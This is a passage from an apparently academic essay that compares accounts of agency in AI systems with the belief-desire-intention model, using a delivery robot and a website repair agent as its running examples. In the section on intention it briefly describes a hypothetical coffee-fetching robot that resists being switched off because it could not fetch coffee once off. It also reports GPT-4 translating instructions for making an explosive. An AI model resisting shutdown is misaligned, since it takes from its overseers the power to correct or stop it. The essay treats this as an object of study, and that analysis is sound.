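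- **Autonomy** is the ability to start acting without a prompt, and to rely on learning more than on what a designer built in.
- **Efficacy** is the ability to affect the world without a human's help or supervision.
- **Planning** is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over a long period.
- **Intentionality** is the ability to act for reasons, which on his account involves having beliefs and reflecting on one's reasons.

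On this account, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Otherwise the two just have different profiles. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, may plan as well as anyone but has little efficacy.

Dung's approach adds most on autonomy and efficacy. Suppose two repair agents have the same beliefs, goals and plans, but one waits for a human to approve each change and the other publishes its changes immediately. The BDI model describes them in the same way, although the second could do far more damage before anyone noticed. A researcher using Dung's dimensions would count how often a human has to start, approve or finish the agent's work.

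He also suggests borrowing a test from animal research. Experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness. If the rat then presses less, it was acting on the value of the food. If it keeps pressing, it was acting from habit. A researcher could likewise tell a trained robot that its usual parcels are now worthless and see whether it still sets out.

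But a system can score high on planning without being committed to its plans. Dung counts a system as a minimal planner if it has learned that some outcomes are worth reaching because of what they lead to later. A system could learn this very well and still change its plan whenever a slightly better one appeared.

### Parts in different systems

Dung assumes that there is one system to score. Owen Cotton-Barratt and his co-author question this in the online essay *Decomposing Agency*. People often picture advanced AI as a very clever human, and so assume that one system will contain everything an agent needs. The essay separates an agent's goals, its ability to plan, its awareness of its situation and its ability to carry out plans, each of which could come from a different system.

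Suppose a shop manager decides that the checkout page must work by noon. Monitoring software reports the errors, a language model writes a repair plan, and another program makes the changes. Together they repair the page, but a researcher who applied the BDI checklist to each part separately would find only a few of its items in each and might conclude that nothing was planning.

On Cotton-Barratt's approach, the researcher would instead work out what each part supplies, then replace one part at a time. If a new language model made the whole system start cutting costs rather than repairing the page, the language model would be supplying goals as well as plans. This matters for safety because a planner without its own goals might be easier to control.

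A commenter on *Decomposing Agency* doubts that designers can mix the parts freely, because what an agent needs to know depends on its goals, and a capable agent also makes plans to find things out. The commenter argues that parts that developed together will probably work better than parts from different sources, and thinks bureaucracies already show this. One author later wrote that the essay asks many more questions than it answers, and that after another year they were not much closer to good answers.

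The BDI model can account for some of this, since a company's budget can be a plan that no single employee holds. But someone first has to decide where the system begins and ends, and the checklist doesn't help with that.

### Active inference

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience on which an agent acts both to get the observations it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose using it to measure agency in AI systems. The agent's beliefs are the probabilities it gives to hidden states of the world after taking in its observations. Its desires are also probabilities, set higher for the observations it prefers. It then chooses the sequence of actions with the lowest "expected free energy", which is roughly

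expected free energy = −(expected fit with preferences) − (expected information gain)

Suppose the delivery robot knows that exactly one of two lifts works, and gives each a 50% chance of being the working one. Looking at a reliable display would give it one bit of information, so the formula favours looking. A second look would give it no new information. In a BDI program, a designer would normally have to add a goal of finding out which lift works, or a plan for checking the display.

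Wilson and colleagues also measure "empowerment", how much an agent's choice of action can affect what it observes. If a robot can press either of two buttons and each reliably takes it to a different floor, its empowerment is one bit. If both buttons lead to the same floor, its empowerment is zero. If each button takes the robot to the wrong floor 10% of the time, its empowerment is about 0.53 bits. Wilson and colleagues apply the measure to a simulated T-shaped maze, in which an agent can go left, go right or consult a cue, and may find cheese or get a shock. By changing the agent's model of the maze, they produce agents with no agency, an intermediate amount and a high amount.

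The BDI checklist omits curiosity and empowerment, which both seem worth measuring in an AI system that explores on its own. But an agent can have many options and never settle on any of them. In this account, beliefs and preferences lead to a choice of policy and then to an action, and nothing stops the agent from dropping that policy if a slightly better one turns up.

Wilson and colleagues claim that when an active inference agent behaves strangely, the cause is a mistaken belief, an unusual preference or a bad model, never the way it decides. Engineers who built an agent on these principles can use this claim to decide where to look for the fault. But a language model has no labelled list of preferences to inspect, and an observer can make almost any behaviour look rational by ascribing strange enough preferences to it.

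### What an agent acts for

Ward and colleagues define intention in terms of the reasons for an action. In their first, simplest definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

Suppose the delivery robot gains 10 units when the parcel reaches the laboratory and loses 2 by making the trip, so going is worth 8 and staying in its dock is worth 0. The trip also keeps a cleaner waiting for the lift, but that wait doesn't change either value.

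| What someone guarantees | Value of staying | Does the robot intend it when it goes? |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel arrives | 10 | Yes, because staying is now at least as good as going was |
| The cleaner has to wait | 0 | No, because going was still better |

An agent may also act for several reasons at once. If the robot carries two parcels worth 6 each, the trip is worth 12 − 2 = 10. Staying is worth only 6 if delivery of one parcel is guaranteed, but 12 if delivery of both is. Ward and colleagues count a set of outcomes as intended if guaranteeing the whole set would make the alternative at least as good, but guaranteeing any smaller part of it would not. By this definition, the robot intends to deliver both parcels.

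The definition also covers means to an end. A robot that fetches coffee may resist being switched off because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. If someone guaranteed that it would stay on, it wouldn't need to resist, so by this definition it intends to stay on.

Researchers can turn the definition into a test of behaviour by bringing about an outcome themselves and seeing whether the agent changes what it does. In the video game CoinRun, some agents were trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one of these agents, it carried on to the end, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. Agents trained with coins in many places changed course.

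Ward and colleagues tried the same test on GPT-4. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it kept dropping hints until the user said the word. The test gave a stranger result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have changed what the model believed about the text, or how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. The test requires a researcher to change the outcome without changing anything else that matters to the agent, which is hard to do with words.

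This test can reveal an agent's purpose without anyone finding a plan inside the agent, which the BDI checklist can't easily do. However, Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from an intention for the future. They say their definition captures commitment because the agent chooses a whole policy, which fixes its later decisions. But a robot with a policy can go upstairs to deliver the parcel and still turn back as soon as the archivist offers it a slightly better job.

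### Human habits and useful explanations

Dung, Cotton-Barratt, Wilson and Ward each suggest measuring something useful that the BDI checklist omits, but none of their approaches requires a researcher to check whether a plan keeps an agent from reopening a settled question. This gap is the best reason to keep intentions on the checklist, unless commitment is only a human habit.

People commit to a plan partly because they have one body and little time. A repair agent may be able to run three copies of itself, each trying a different repair on its own copy of the website, and keep the best. It then has no reason to choose a repair beforehand, so someone looking for a consistency check at that stage might wrongly call it indecisive. But it has to choose before the repair goes live, because customers can use only one checkout page. The checklist still applies, but the researcher has to look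 for commitment later than a human would need it.

Human terms can also make a system look more coherent than it is. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, points out that language models may change their behaviour because of irrelevant features of a prompt. He would describe a system as an agent to the extent that it adapts reliably to achieve coherent goals in many kinds of environment. An agent that repairs the page only when asked politely does badly by this standard. Nor does having intentions require the rest of human psychology, since on Bratman's account even a company can have them without most of the attitudes a person would have.

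The model's human origin helps when people need an explanation. In his 2019 article "Explanation in Artificial Intelligence", Tim Miller reviewed research on explanation in philosophy and psychology. He argued that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, and that they explain deliberate behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. If a shop's manager asks why the agent restored yesterday's page instead of repairing today's, she can use the answer that the agent planned to have the page working by noon and believed a repair would take longer, but a complete list of the agent's activations would not help her.

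List adds that without such explanations we would have to explain human choices the way we explain heat diffusion or the motion of the planets, and give up much of social science. That is a good reason to explain people by their beliefs and intentions, but it doesn't show that the same kind of explanation is true of the repair agent. The manager may accept the agent's explanation just because it sounds like something a colleague would say. To check it, she could give the agent a copy of the broken page and the whole afternoon to work on it. If it still restores yesterday's version, the noon deadline was probably not the reason.
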